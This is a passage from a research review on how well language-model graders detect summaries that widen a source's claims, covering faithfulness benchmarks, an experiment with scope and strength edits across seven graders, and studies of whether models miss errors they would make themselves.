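They also tried breaking each claim into who, what, when, where, why and how. The invented claim shows why this can fail. The source mentions people with insomnia, better sleep and an online course, so every part of the claim has a matching phrase, but together those phrases don't support the full claim. On one dataset, the breakdown lowered a model's accuracy by 27.6 points. Across the cases where the breakdown lowered accuracy, checking the evidence again against the full claim recovered about half of the loss.

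Dey and Collomosse call evidence an "undercutter" if it seems to support a claim until the reader considers its context, missing conditions or omitted contrary findings. This category is the closest to scope inflation, and they state that their method does not solve it.

Specialized entailment models offer a stricter test in principle, but they have trouble with reworded text. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, a small entailment model found errors about as well as a language model when answers stayed close to their source. On summaries, which paraphrase more, the entailment model's balanced accuracy was 52%, where 50% is chance. Training data can also introduce errors. Part of the data for the *MiniCheck* models consists of summary sentences that were written by GPT-4 and assumed to be faithful to their short source passages. Any sentence that widened the scope of its source would have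 trained the models to accept widened claims as supported.

Singha Roy and colleagues spelled out the comparison in the rubric for their final grader, where the evidence needed to defeat a claim depends on how strong the claim is. Isolated failures do not defeat "X can work", but one sound counterexample defeats "X always works". For "X generally works", the evidence must bear on how often X works. The invented summary is closest to "X generally works", so a grader following the rubric should ask whether one trial of older adults can establish how people with insomnia generally respond.

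In pairwise grading, the grader chooses between two summaries instead of checking whether the source supports each one. If both summaries drop the age limit, the grader still picks a winner, and the result does not show that both are too broad. If only one drops it, the verdict depends on how the grader weighs scope against brevity and fluency. A second text may also distract the grader from the source. Kumar and colleagues found that giving a grader the news article made its error reports more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain.

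### Turning verdicts into a score

A widened claim may barely affect the score even when the grader catches it. FActScore weights every fact equally, and biographies by the search-based system PerplexityAI contained about 41 facts each. One rejected fact would lower the score of a text that long by about 2.4 points, whether it was a minor date or the main conclusion.

Min and colleagues considered a label for partial support but rejected it because its definition may be subjective and annotators might disagree. Their method assumes that whether a source supports a fact is "undebatable", an assumption that fits research conclusions poorly. They chose biographies partly because such texts are specific and objective.

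*WiCE* (2023), a dataset of Wikipedia claims and the web pages they cite, includes a "partially supported" label. Annotators also mark the unsupported words in each claim, which works for an invented name but not for a missing age limit, which has no words to mark. LLM-AggreFact includes WiCE among its ten datasets but uses only two labels, so it has no "partially supported" label.

A benchmark's cutoff for faithfulness also matters. *Averaging Bias* (2026) documents how DiverSumm, a collection of human-labelled summaries, converts graded judgements into binary ones. For two of its datasets, a summary counts as faithful only if its consistency score is 5 out of 5. This keeps summaries with small faults from counting as faithful, but it puts a summary that slightly widens a claim in the same class as a fabricated one.

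Two recent proposals split the single score into parts, but neither scores scope separately. *CHI* (2026) reports errors in entities, relations and quantities separately. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, adds a measure of how many relevant facts a text covers, because a model can score well by stating very little. In one benchmark, the model with the highest precision (0.89) covered only 46% of the relevant facts. A coverage measure would show that the invented summary never mentions age, if age is on the list of relevant facts. But a summary could include the participants' ages in one sentence and still contain a conclusion about everyone in the next.

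### What current benchmarks say about omitted qualifiers

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, contains 1,719 requests, each with a document that the answer must stick to. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used three language models as graders in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*. The grading instructions are among the strictest. For two of the graders, the chosen prompt requires an excerpt that "fully" entails each sentence, tells the grader to be very strict, and allows only trivial world knowledge. A response fails if it contains a single ungrounded claim.

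Read literally, these instructions rule out the invented summary, but they don't mention populations, doses, durations or other qualifiers. In the worked example, "Apples are red" passes because the source contains "Apples are red fruits". Both statements are generic, so the example gives no guidance on evidence that is narrower than the claim. The third grader is told only to judge whether each sentence is accurate when checked against the evidence. With these prompts, the graders passed between 32% and 56% of the responses that people had labelled inaccurate for errors of any kind.

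The gap could affect real items in the benchmark. One public request asks for a summary of a French hospital's study of pregnancy outcomes in women aged 40 and over, and the grader prompts do not specify whether leaving out the hospital or the age group is an error. Jacovi and colleagues filter out evasive answers using a rubric and a baseline response, but an answer that widens the study's conclusion can still fully address the request. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes the second version of the benchmark, which keeps the same requests and updates the grader models.

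*FaithBench* gives annotators more options for an unsupported passage. They can label it "unwanted", "questionable" if people may disagree about it, or "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports it and a reader would accept it. A widened but plausible claim could receive any of the three labels. When the benchmark scores graders, it counts questionable passages as hallucinations and benign ones as acceptable. A follow-up, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), tests graders against the same human labels.

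Under the stricter scheme of Ding and colleagues, the invented summary cannot count as supported, because the source does not imply it. Its category then depends on outside evidence, and if there is none to support it, the summary is "fabricated". If later trials showed that the course works for people with insomnia generally, the summary would become "out-dependent", an intermediate class for sentences that follow from the document together with outside knowledge. The writer would have dropped the same limits in both cases. The dulaglutide summary raises this problem in practice, since the drug's current label supports part of what the trial abstract did not.

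None of these benchmarks scores scope separately. The rubric of Singha Roy and colleagues combines scope and certainty in one mark. Chen and colleagues report the two separately, but they use their edited claims to test graders, not to score summaries.

*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) defines overclaiming as overstating the "scope, exclusivity, or certainty" of a scientific claim, and states that no dedicated metric for it exists. The paper therefore measures only certainty, through how confident the wording sounds and how much probability the model assigned to its own words. The wording measure was essentially uncorrelated with the paper's two decomposition-based support scores, so a good support score is little evidence that a text isn't overconfident. Neither certainty measure is designed to detect a change in scope,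 such as from "adults over 65" to "people with insomnia".

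## Testing graders with small edits that widen a claim

To test whether a grader detects scope inflation, researchers can take a claim that fits its evidence, widen it by a few words and see whether the verdict changes. Chen and colleagues tried this with seven graders in August 2026, and also audited the public label sets that researchers use to check graders. On average, the graders changed their verdict on 32% of the edits that made a claim broader or more forceful, and on 5.5% of the edits that altered only the wording. This is good evidence that small, cheap models often fail to react to widened claims, but much weaker evidence about the best models of late 2026.

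### Two measures that only work together

Chen and colleagues describe each grader with two numbers. Invariance, S, is the probability that a verdict stays the same after a harmless edit, such as reordering the clauses. Sensitivity to change, R, is the probability that a verdict changes after an edit that makes the claim exceed its evidence. If J(x) is the verdict on claim x, and T(x) is the edited claim, then:

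- S = P[J(x) = J(T(x))] when T is harmless
- R = P[J(x) ≠ J(T(x))] when T makes the claim broader or more forceful

Neither S nor R is very informative alone. A grader that passes everything never changes its verdict, so it has a perfect S of 1 but an R of 0. A grader that reverses its verdict whenever the wording changes has an R of 1 but an S of 0. Both graders are useless, yet each has an average score of 0.5.

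Less extreme graders can mislead in the same way. A grader that changed its verdict at random on 40% of all edits would have an R of 0.40, above the average in this study, and only its S of 0.60 would reveal the problem. The useful comparison is between R and 1 − S, the rate at which harmless edits change the verdict.

A strict grader that reacts to tiny differences will tend to have a high R and a low S. The team therefore asked each grader for a numerical score instead of a yes or no, applied its own cutoffs to turn the scores into verdicts, and compared the graders at cutoffs where S was at least 0.90.

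R counts any change of verdict between the original claim and the widened one, even a change in the wrong direction, so it differs from sensitivity in the usual sense. A grader that rejected both claims would have flagged the error, but its R for that pair would be 0. An R of 0.32 therefore does not mean a miss rate of 68%.

### Deciding which edits widen a claim

The edits fall into two groups. Scope edits widen the population a claim covers, extend the claim to a neighbouring domain, strengthen a quantifier, or present one observation as a lasting property. Strength edits add an intensifier or delete either a hedge or the conditions under which the effect appeared. For example, a scope edit could change "may improve performance in this basin" to "may improve performance in all basins", while a strength edit could change it to "substantially and consistently improves performance in this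 basin".

The models that made, checked and graded the edits came from separate families. The editing model had instructions to change only one element, keep the facts and stay within 10% of the original length.

People judged whether each edit widened the claim, because a model had done this badly. In an earlier version, the checking model also had to confirm that each edit widened the claim. It rejected all 12 strength edits, each time noting a change but calling it unimportant. With that filter, the test would have included only edits a model could already detect.

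Three paid annotators with knowledge of the relevant fields independently labelled all 478 pairs of sentences. They saw each pair in random order with its evidence, and did not know which sentence had been edited. They decided which sentence, if either, claimed more than the evidence supported, and quoted the words responsible. Their instructions warned that deleting words can widen a claim, because someone looking only for additions would call such a pair a tie.

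Pairs of annotators agreed 85% of the time on average, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.776. Agreement was almost identical for scope edits (90%) and strength edits (89%), so people did not find either kind much harder to judge.

A pair entered the final test only if most annotators agreed that the edit had its intended effect. This left 116 scope edits, 130 strength edits and 96 harmless ones. Among the scope and strength edits, the type that restated one observation as a standing property failed most often, with only 26 of 45 pairs kept. In many of the 19 dropped pairs, the annotators agreed that the claim had not widened. This supports the earlier doubt about treating every shift from past to present tense as an overgeneralization.

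Two types of harmless edit that lengthened the sentence were also excluded. At first, the editing model padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a new claim. A filter removed those phrases, but the annotators still disagreed about whether describing something more fully changes what a sentence claims. The remaining harmless edits changed only formatting, formality or clause order. Extra length is known to sway graders, so the reported S values are probably too high for harmless edits in general.

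### What the seven graders caught

The table gives each grader's results, along with how often it gave the same score when it graded the same item again.

| Grader | S | R | R, scope edits | R, strength edits | Same score on repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 | 41% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 | 100% |
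| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 | 68% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 | 97% |
| Mean | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 | |

Even Haiku, the most sensitive grader, did not react to 37% of the scope edits. Its scores were also the least repeatable, but noise cannot explain its high R, because it would also have changed Haiku's verdicts on harmless edits, and only 8% of those verdicts changed.

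The ranking is less exact than the table suggests. With 96 harmless pairs, the 0.90 floor allows up to nine changed verdicts. DeepSeek and Nemotron each had nine, while GLM and Llama each had only two. GLM's coarse scores left only two usable cutoffs, so the team could not set GLM closer to the floor, where its R might have been higher.

All seven graders reacted more often to scope edits than to strength edits, although Llama's difference was only 0.003. The average gap was 0.121, and resampling the original sentences gave a range of 0.052 to 0.189. Scope edits tended to lengthen sentences and strength edits to shorten them, but the gap remained when the team analyzed lengthening and shortening edits separately.

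A single overstatement score would hide this difference. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses one such score, from 0 to 1, for how far a paper's claims exceed its evidence in scope or strength. Its automated scores agreed fairly well with two human raters on 30 claims (0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement), but a low score could mean that a grader caught the scope problems but missed the strength problems.

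Chen and colleagues write that graders notice when a claim covers more but largely miss when it is stated more strongly. The first half overstates how well the graders did, since they did not react to 62% of the scope edits. Before the experiment, the team predicted an R of 0.57 for scope and 0.24 for strength. The strength prediction was close, but the graders did much worse on scope than predicted.

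The rates also varied a lot within each group:

| Edit | Chen and colleagues' group | Pairs | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier | scope | 31 | 44.5% |
| Extend to a neighbouring domain | scope | 25 | 44.5% |
| Delete the conditions | strength | 33 | 37.9% |
| Restate one observation as a standing property | scope | 26 | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | scope | 34 | 29.9% |
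| Add an intensifier | strength | 49 | 23.5% |
| Delete a hedge | strength | 48 | 21.0% |

Graders caught scope edits least often when the edit widened the population, for example by turning a result about adults over 65 into one about everybody with insomnia.

### Where deleted conditions belong

Chen and colleagues classify deleted conditions as strength edits, but by the definition used here they are scope edits. Moving them to scope widens the gap between the two groups' averages, weighted by the number of pairs, from 0.121 to 0.159. The scope average barely changes, from 0.383 to 0.382, because graders caught deleted conditions about as often as the average scope edit. The strength average falls from 0.262 to 0.223 because that group loses the edit that graders caught most often.

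The new grouping, which moves only the deleted conditions, also fits the data better. It explains about 71% of the variation among the seven rates in the table, compared with 40% for the original grouping and 50% for an alternative that Chen and colleagues considered afterwards. This is suggestive at most, because there are only seven rates and the new grouping was chosen after the results were known. But the conclusion that graders catch changes in scope more often than changes in strength does not depend on how the team classified the deleted conditions.

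The result counts against Chen and colleagues' explanation for the gap. They expected graders to miss strength edits because deleting a hedge or a condition leaves no visible trace, but the graders caught deleted conditions more often than added intensifiers, which are visible in the sentence. The size of an edit may matter more than its visibility. Deleting the conditions changed a sentence's length by a median of 13%, compared with about 4% for adding an intensifier or deleting a hedge.

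### Claims the experiment does not support

According to Chen and colleagues' abstract, pressure to be accurate moves scope and strength in opposite directions, but they never tested this. Section 5.3 of their paper lists the two effects as "Not measured here", and the figures in an appendix (a fall of 0.09 for scope and a rise of 0.14 for strength) are predictions. The hypothesis is that a model told to be accurate narrows its claims but drops its hedges to sound more certain, which would explain why Peters and Chin-Yee's accuracy prompt backfired.

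They also say they tested whether combining several graders, or having one grader vote repeatedly, raises S without raising R, but an appendix lists both tests as not yet run.

The graders often failed to react to widened claims written by an outside model, which is consistent with a general insensitivity to widening. The experiment can't show whether each grader misses the same limits it would drop in its own summaries, because the graders never summarized anything.

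Claude Haiku is the most sensitive grader here and Llama 4 Scout the least. This resembles the summarization results in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, where Claude models widened claims least and LLaMA 3.3 widened them most. But the two studies used different versions of these models, and more careful models may simply be better at both tasks.

### Do stronger graders do better?

All seven graders were small or inexpensive models. Chen and colleagues cite Haiku 4.5's R of 0.561 as evidence that their results don't reflect a weak set of graders, but Haiku 4.5 was the cheapest Claude model of its generation. The sixfold range in R suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal.

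In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, a 2026 pilot study, Haiku 4.5 and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the same answers. Sonnet flagged many more added claims in the answers of both models under test, and the study attributes the difference mostly to leniency in Haiku. This is only a hint about how Haiku would grade widened claims, because adding a claim is a different error from widening one and Sonnet's extra flags may be wrong.

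The same problem affects a much larger comparison in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026). Three graders checked 11,943 claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro had made while citing YouTube videos. The graders read each video's transcript, title and description, and could label a claim "overstated" if it exaggerated the certainty or scope of the evidence.

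GPT-5.2 rejected between 12.2% and 18.7% of the claims, depending on the subject, and labelled 60 to 66% of those as overstated. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast rejected only 3.7 to 6.5%, mostly for details missing from the source. Given the same instructions, GPT-5.2 labelled roughly one in ten of all claims as overstated, while the other two labelled about one in a hundred or fewer that way.

GPT-5.2 may be better at noticing overstatement, or it may just be stricter. The human labels do not show which. In a sample of 102 claims, one annotator accepted 12 that GPT-5.2 had rejected. In a separate sample, the other annotator found 46 unsupported claims, and GPT-5.2 had missed only one of them. Gemini 3 Flash had rejected about half the claims in each sample, so the samples probably contain few of the claims that only GPT-5.2 considered overstated.

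*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested strong graders by inserting one error at a time into medical answers by OpenAI's o3 model and scoring both versions with the rubrics of existing benchmarks. One of the 13 error types was overgeneralization, such as extending a result from severe, treatment-resistant depression to depression in general. In two-thirds of 18 ratings, clinicians judged that the planted overgeneralizations could change a patient's diagnosis or management.

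On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, GPT-4.1 most often gave the original and the flawed answer the same score. Its paired score was 0.599, where 1 means the original always scores higher, 0.5 is chance, and a tie counts as half. Ties were also the most common outcome when Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 graded 2,039 pairs. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4's result was close to chance.

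These figures combine all 13 error types, so they do not measure how well the graders detect scope inflation. The graders also had no source text and checked each answer against a fixed list of criteria. If no criterion covers the altered fact, even an excellent grader has little basis for lowering the score. A stronger model may therefore make little difference unless it is also instructed to check scope.

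Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *MAWILE*, measured reactions to both harmless and harmful edits, as Chen and colleagues did, but used general flaws such as unmet requirements. Their graders included GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash:

| Grader | Flaws detected, conversations | Flaws detected, maths answers | Verdicts changed by harmless edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63–65% | 41–55% | 1–6% |
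| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65–69% | 49–68% | 0.3–12% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash reacted to about two-thirds of the flaws in conversations, but to only a quarter of Chen and colleagues' edits. The two studies used different scales and cutoffs, so these numbers are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a grader can notice most ordinary flaws and yet miss most overstated claims.

Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to summarization in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, although they designed it to examine the models writing the summaries. They altered terms in radiology reports and had six models summarize the original and altered versions. GPT-5 then listed the differences between the summaries. Even for the best writer, GPT-5-mini, the list left out 22.3% of the changes to diagnostic certainty. Paschali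 and colleagues treat these as failures by the writer, but GPT-5 may have overlooked some of the differences. GPT-5 agreed with two radiologists (macro-F1 of 0.55 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.53), but neither level of agreement was high.

Graders also miss some widened claims in ordinary use. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts conducted a blind review of 100 claims that an automated verifier had accepted. They found five errors, none of them invented content. One claim broadened the group of patients eligible for low-risk exercise, which is scope inflation. Another raised a recommendation from Class IIa ("should be considered") to Class I ("is recommended"), which is strength inflation. The other three gave slightly wrong numerical limits.

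A second grader had refuted three of the five, so adding one can help. After adjusting for how the claims were sampled, the study estimates that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong. This is reassuring for readers of those answers. The verifier's miss rate is a separate figure that depends on both how many errors it caught and how many it let through.

None of these studies gives a leading model a source text and pairs of claims that differ only in scope. Chen and colleagues have released their edits and human labels, so running the same test on current models should be fairly easy.

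### Does it help to see both versions?

Letting a grader compare the widened claim with the original might not help. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025) found that comparing answers side by side was usually harder than judging them singly. It used 1,001 answers from Reddit's AskScience forum, along with false versions made by negating a statement or swapping a term. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 67% on single answers to 60% on pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of false answers a model catches with the share of answers it flags that are actually false, fell from 0.67 to 0.53.

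F1 fell for eight of the nine models, but accuracy did not always fall. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy rose from 65% to 71%. The models are older and had no source text, and the errors were outright falsehoods.

Chen and colleagues' checking model had an easier task in one respect, because it was given both sentences and the evidence, and was asked whether the edited sentence was broader. It flagged 24.1% of 957 scope edits and 8.8% of 794 strength edits. People had not confirmed that these edits widened the claims, so some may not have.

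## Whether a grader misses the errors it would make itself

Chen and colleagues' seven graders did not react to most widened claims, but an outside model wrote all of those claims. Developers may use the same model to write summaries and to check them. That model may be most likely to miss a dropped limit when it would have dropped the limit itself. No published study appears to have tested this on overgeneralized summaries with expert labels. Studies of exam questions, flawed answers and medical images suggest that models tend to accept the kinds of error they make. However, there may be simpler explanations, such as some errors being hard for any model to spot.

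### Is checking easier than writing?

A model that summarizes the dulaglutide trial will leave out the 26-week duration if it treats the duration as a detail of the experiment and not as a limit on the finding. If the same model treats the duration the same way when it grades the summary, it will pass the summary. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with questions about medical images, where checking an answer can turn into solving the problem again with a plausible answer already in view.

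A grader may still catch errors it would make itself, because many things are easier to check than to produce. A Sudoku can take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. A writer has to balance accuracy against length and readability, and may drop a limit for brevity without misreading the source. A grader only has to decide whether a claim goes further than its source. There is also some evidence that models can recognize limits they would otherwise drop. In Singha Roy and colleagues' experiment, instructions to keep the limits halved Claude Sonnet 5's smoothing even when it already had the full documents.

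Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found that how much checking helps depends on the task. They tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and estimated how much more accurate a model's answers would be if a verifier filtered out the ones it rejected. Filtering helped most with Sudoku, logic and mathematics. It helped less with science and general knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

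Checking scope resembles both kinds of task. The grader may have everything it needs in front of it, as in a Sudoku. But unless its instructions specify which omissions count as errors, it has to judge whether a limit matters, as the writer did.

### Models that are wrong in the same way

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. It used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

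Part of this overlap probably comes from the questions. Some wrong options are usually more tempting than others, so two unrelated students would also tend to pick the same one. But agreement also depended on the models. On the larger leaderboard, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company, and about 8 points higher for two with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

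Kim and colleagues then simulated a grader by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the grader had made the same mistake. It also lowered the scores of stronger models, whose correct answers were marked wrong when they differed from the grader's errors. A real grader also reads the answer it is grading and may revise its own, so the simulation shows what would happen if a grader only compared each answer with its own.

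Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested real graders. They measured the similarity of two models with a statistic called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. Correcting for expected agreement matters because two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and higher values mean they make more of the same mistakes.

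Nine graders then marked 39 models' free-text answers to exam questions, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). All nine graders gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after adjusting for the accuracy of the model being marked.

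This is better evidence than the simulation, but it compares average marks over a whole benchmark, so it does not show that graders passed the errors they would have made themselves. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish causation. A grader might also give a similar model's answers higher marks than they deserve because of their style.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found, like Kim and colleagues, that more capable models made more similar mistakes. All of these models are much less capable than those of late 2026. If the trend has continued, graders from different companies will increasingly miss the same limits, and a failure that began in one model will look like a general insensitivity to those limits.

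### Does a model judge best what it can answer?

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models answer questions and then judge other models' answers to the same questions. At first, the ability to answer a question and the ability to judge answers to it seem closely linked. On one set of exam questions, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89% as a judge on the questions it had answered correctly, and 33% on the rest.

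Most of that gap comes from the answers under review. The judges chose "correct" 11 to 22 percentage points more often than they should have. This makes their judgments more accurate on easy questions, where most answers are right, and those tend to be questions the judge can answer too. Lin and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation between how well each judge answered and how well it judged on three datasets, holding fixed whether the answer under review was correct. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 cases and never reached 0.5.

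Lin and colleagues conclude that judging ability is largely independent of answering ability, which is evidence against graders missing the errors they would make themselves. But they measure only whether the judge answers a question wrong, not which wrong answer it gives. Suppose the right answer is B and the judge would answer C. It will probably accept C from another model, but it may well reject D. Rejecting D is a correct judgment on a question the judge gets wrong, so it lowers the correlation between answering and judging. A judge could therefore accept every error it would make itself and still show only a weak correlation.

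When Lin and colleagues gave each judge its own answers as a reference, the correlation rose above 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. This suggests that the judges did more than compare each answer with their own when they had no reference.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, looked at whether models can judge corrections that they could not make. They had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in answers by OpenAI's o3. Some of the errors were omissions. In one, a command to delete inactive accounts from a database became a command to delete all accounts. This closely resembles scope inflation, except that it widens a command rather than a finding.

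Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 Flash each revised the flawed answers with and without feedback about the error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, and asked graders which revision was better. The table shows how often the graders picked the corrected one.

| Model that wrote the revisions | Graded by the same model | Graded by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
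|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67.6% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.4% | 54.6% |

Qwen was less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro at grading Qwen's own revisions. Qwen may miss errors that it also makes, but Gemini 3.1 Pro is a much stronger model and would probably do better on anyone's text. Gemini 3 Flash graded its own revisions no worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Either Flash had no blind spot here, or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which comes from the same family, shared it. An equally skilled grader from another family would help to separate these explanations.

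Another comparison comes closer to testing the idea. When Gemini 3 Flash graded Qwen's revisions, it picked the corrected one 87.7% of the time for errors it had fixed without feedback in its own revisions, and 72.2% of the time for errors it had fixed only with feedback. Gemini wrote neither of the revisions it was comparing, so a preference for its own text cannot explain the gap. A shared blind spot would produce this gap, but the errors Gemini could not fix alone may also have been harder. To rule that out, we would need to know how a different grader did on the same two sets of errors.

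The graders could detect these errors when the flawed version differed from o3's original answer only in the planted error. In that comparison, a grader preferred the original in at least 96% of cases, and in 98.7% of cases where the error was an omission. It struggled with the revisions, which also differed in style and structure. Real summaries are probably hard to check for the same reason, since they differ from their sources in almost every sentence.

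### Every writer crossed with every grader

Lu and colleagues compared how models grade their own answers, answers from other models in their family, and answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. When grading a different model, graders also accepted more wrong answers if that model's solutions were more similar to their own.

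Strong models solve the easy problems, so the mistakes they do make may be hard for anyone to detect. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of errors in its own answers than in other models' answers. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's answers, so Gemini's result may not reflect a blind spot for its own errors. A fair test has to account for how hard each model's errors are to catch.

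Jin and colleagues did this with six small open models that answered questions about medical images. When the models checked their own answers, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones on average. In a separate experiment, every model judged every model's wrong answers without knowing who had written them, for a total of 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 answers. The statistical model allowed for:

- how lenient each grader was in general
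- how easily graders accepted each writer's errors
- how difficult each question and each answer was
- how lenient each grader was on each question

After these adjustments, a model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. The effect was statistically significant for all six models. This is the strongest evidence that models are worse at catching their own errors, although it does not show why.

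One possible reason is favouritism. To test this, Jin and colleagues had the models judge 1,200 answers, half of them correct. A model that merely favours its own text should favour its correct and incorrect answers equally. On average, models favoured their own answers by 7.1 percentage points more when the answer was wrong (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0), so the researchers conclude that favouritism cannot fully explain the result.

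That average depends heavily on Gemma 4, which had a difference of 26 points. The other five models average only 3.3. MedGemma had the largest effect in the main experiment, but it favoured its own correct answers by 14 points and its own wrong ones by 13.

But an equal advantage for right and wrong answers does not rule out a blind spot either. A grader that checks an answer by solving the problem again will tend to agree with its earlier answer, right or wrong. When the models answered a question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, the new answer matched or was compatible with the old error 79% of the time.

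A cleaner test would use cases where two writers made the same mistake. If Gemma accepts "left lung" from another model as readily as from itself, the problem is how it reads the image, not who wrote the answer. It is unclear how far results from small models and medical images apply to summaries, where the source is text and the error may be a matter of degree.

### When the evidence leaves out the limit

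Writers and graders can also fail together because they rely on the same misleading text. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied an AI research assistant for a digitized historical archive. The archive has 4,772 documents dated 1920, but the search tool returned only 20 and reported "Found 20 document(s)". An assistant reading this message may tell the user that the archive has 20 documents from that year, which turns a statement about part of the archive into one about all of it.

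Jeffries gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google either the original tool output or a clearer version that stated what was missing. Models from the other two companies then graded each answer. The last column covers only false answers based on the original output.

| What the original output did not make clear | False answers, original output | False answers, clear output | False answers that graders accepted |
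|---|---|---|---|
| How much text the tool had searched | 100% | 8% | 95% |
| How many documents matched | 62% | 0% | 92% |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% | 92% |
| Which numbering system an identifier belonged to | 100% | 94% | 50% |

In another test, Jeffries kept the false answers the same and changed only the tool output that the graders saw. For search coverage, result counts and page estimates, the graders accepted the false answers in all 90 verdicts with the original output and rejected them in all 90 with the clear version.

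A weakness specific to one model cannot explain these errors, because the graders came from different companies. The evidence did not include the limit, so if faithfulness means agreement with the tool output, many of the acceptances were arguably correct. A grader faces the same problem when it checks a summary against an abstract that omits the participants' age range.

Jeffries also gave graders the missing facts for 46 of the false answers. Acceptance fell from 96% to 61% when graders still had to judge whether the output supported the answer, and to zero when they had to judge whether the answer was correct. Changing the question without adding the facts made no real difference.

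The identifiers are an exception. Users asked for the number of a page scan, which the output did not contain. With the original output, models from all three companies gave some other identifier in every answer, but graders from the same companies rejected half of these answers. Checking seems to have been easier than writing here, although the graders may have rejected some answers for other faults.

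### What reading generics as broad would do to a grader

In the survey by Peters and colleagues, both chatbots rated generics as broader and more credible than laypeople did. ChatGPT-5's gap with laypeople was much larger for credibility (1.05 points) than for breadth (0.25), while DeepSeek's two gaps were similar (0.69 and 0.53).

These tendencies could affect grading in opposite ways. A grader that takes "the drug lowers blood sugar" as a claim about nearly everyone should notice that a trial in 154 young people does not establish it. But a grader that finds the claim credible may accept it for that reason. DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing established knowledge or related findings, which is reasonable when judging whether a claim is true but a poor way to check whether it is faithful to one source.

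Reading generics as broad helps a grader catch scope inflation only if it also reads the source's wording as narrower. Both models rated past-tense conclusions as narrower than generic ones by a smaller margin than laypeople did, if at all, so a grader that reads them the same way should often miss a change from "lowered" to "lowers". The survey gives less reason to expect unusual trouble with deleted hedges, because the models distinguished between hedged and generic conclusions about as much as laypeople did. However, Chen and colleagues' graders caught deleted hedges less often than any other edit.

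In the survey, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek preferred different wordings for reporting a finding, but they responded to tense in much the same way when they rated conclusions. ChatGPT-5 often picked the bare generic as the best wording and never picked the past tense, while DeepSeek picked the generic in 4% of its responses and the past tense in 40%. This suggests that a model's preferred wording may be a poor guide to what it will miss as a grader, though two models are too few to settle the matter.

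### A direct test on summaries

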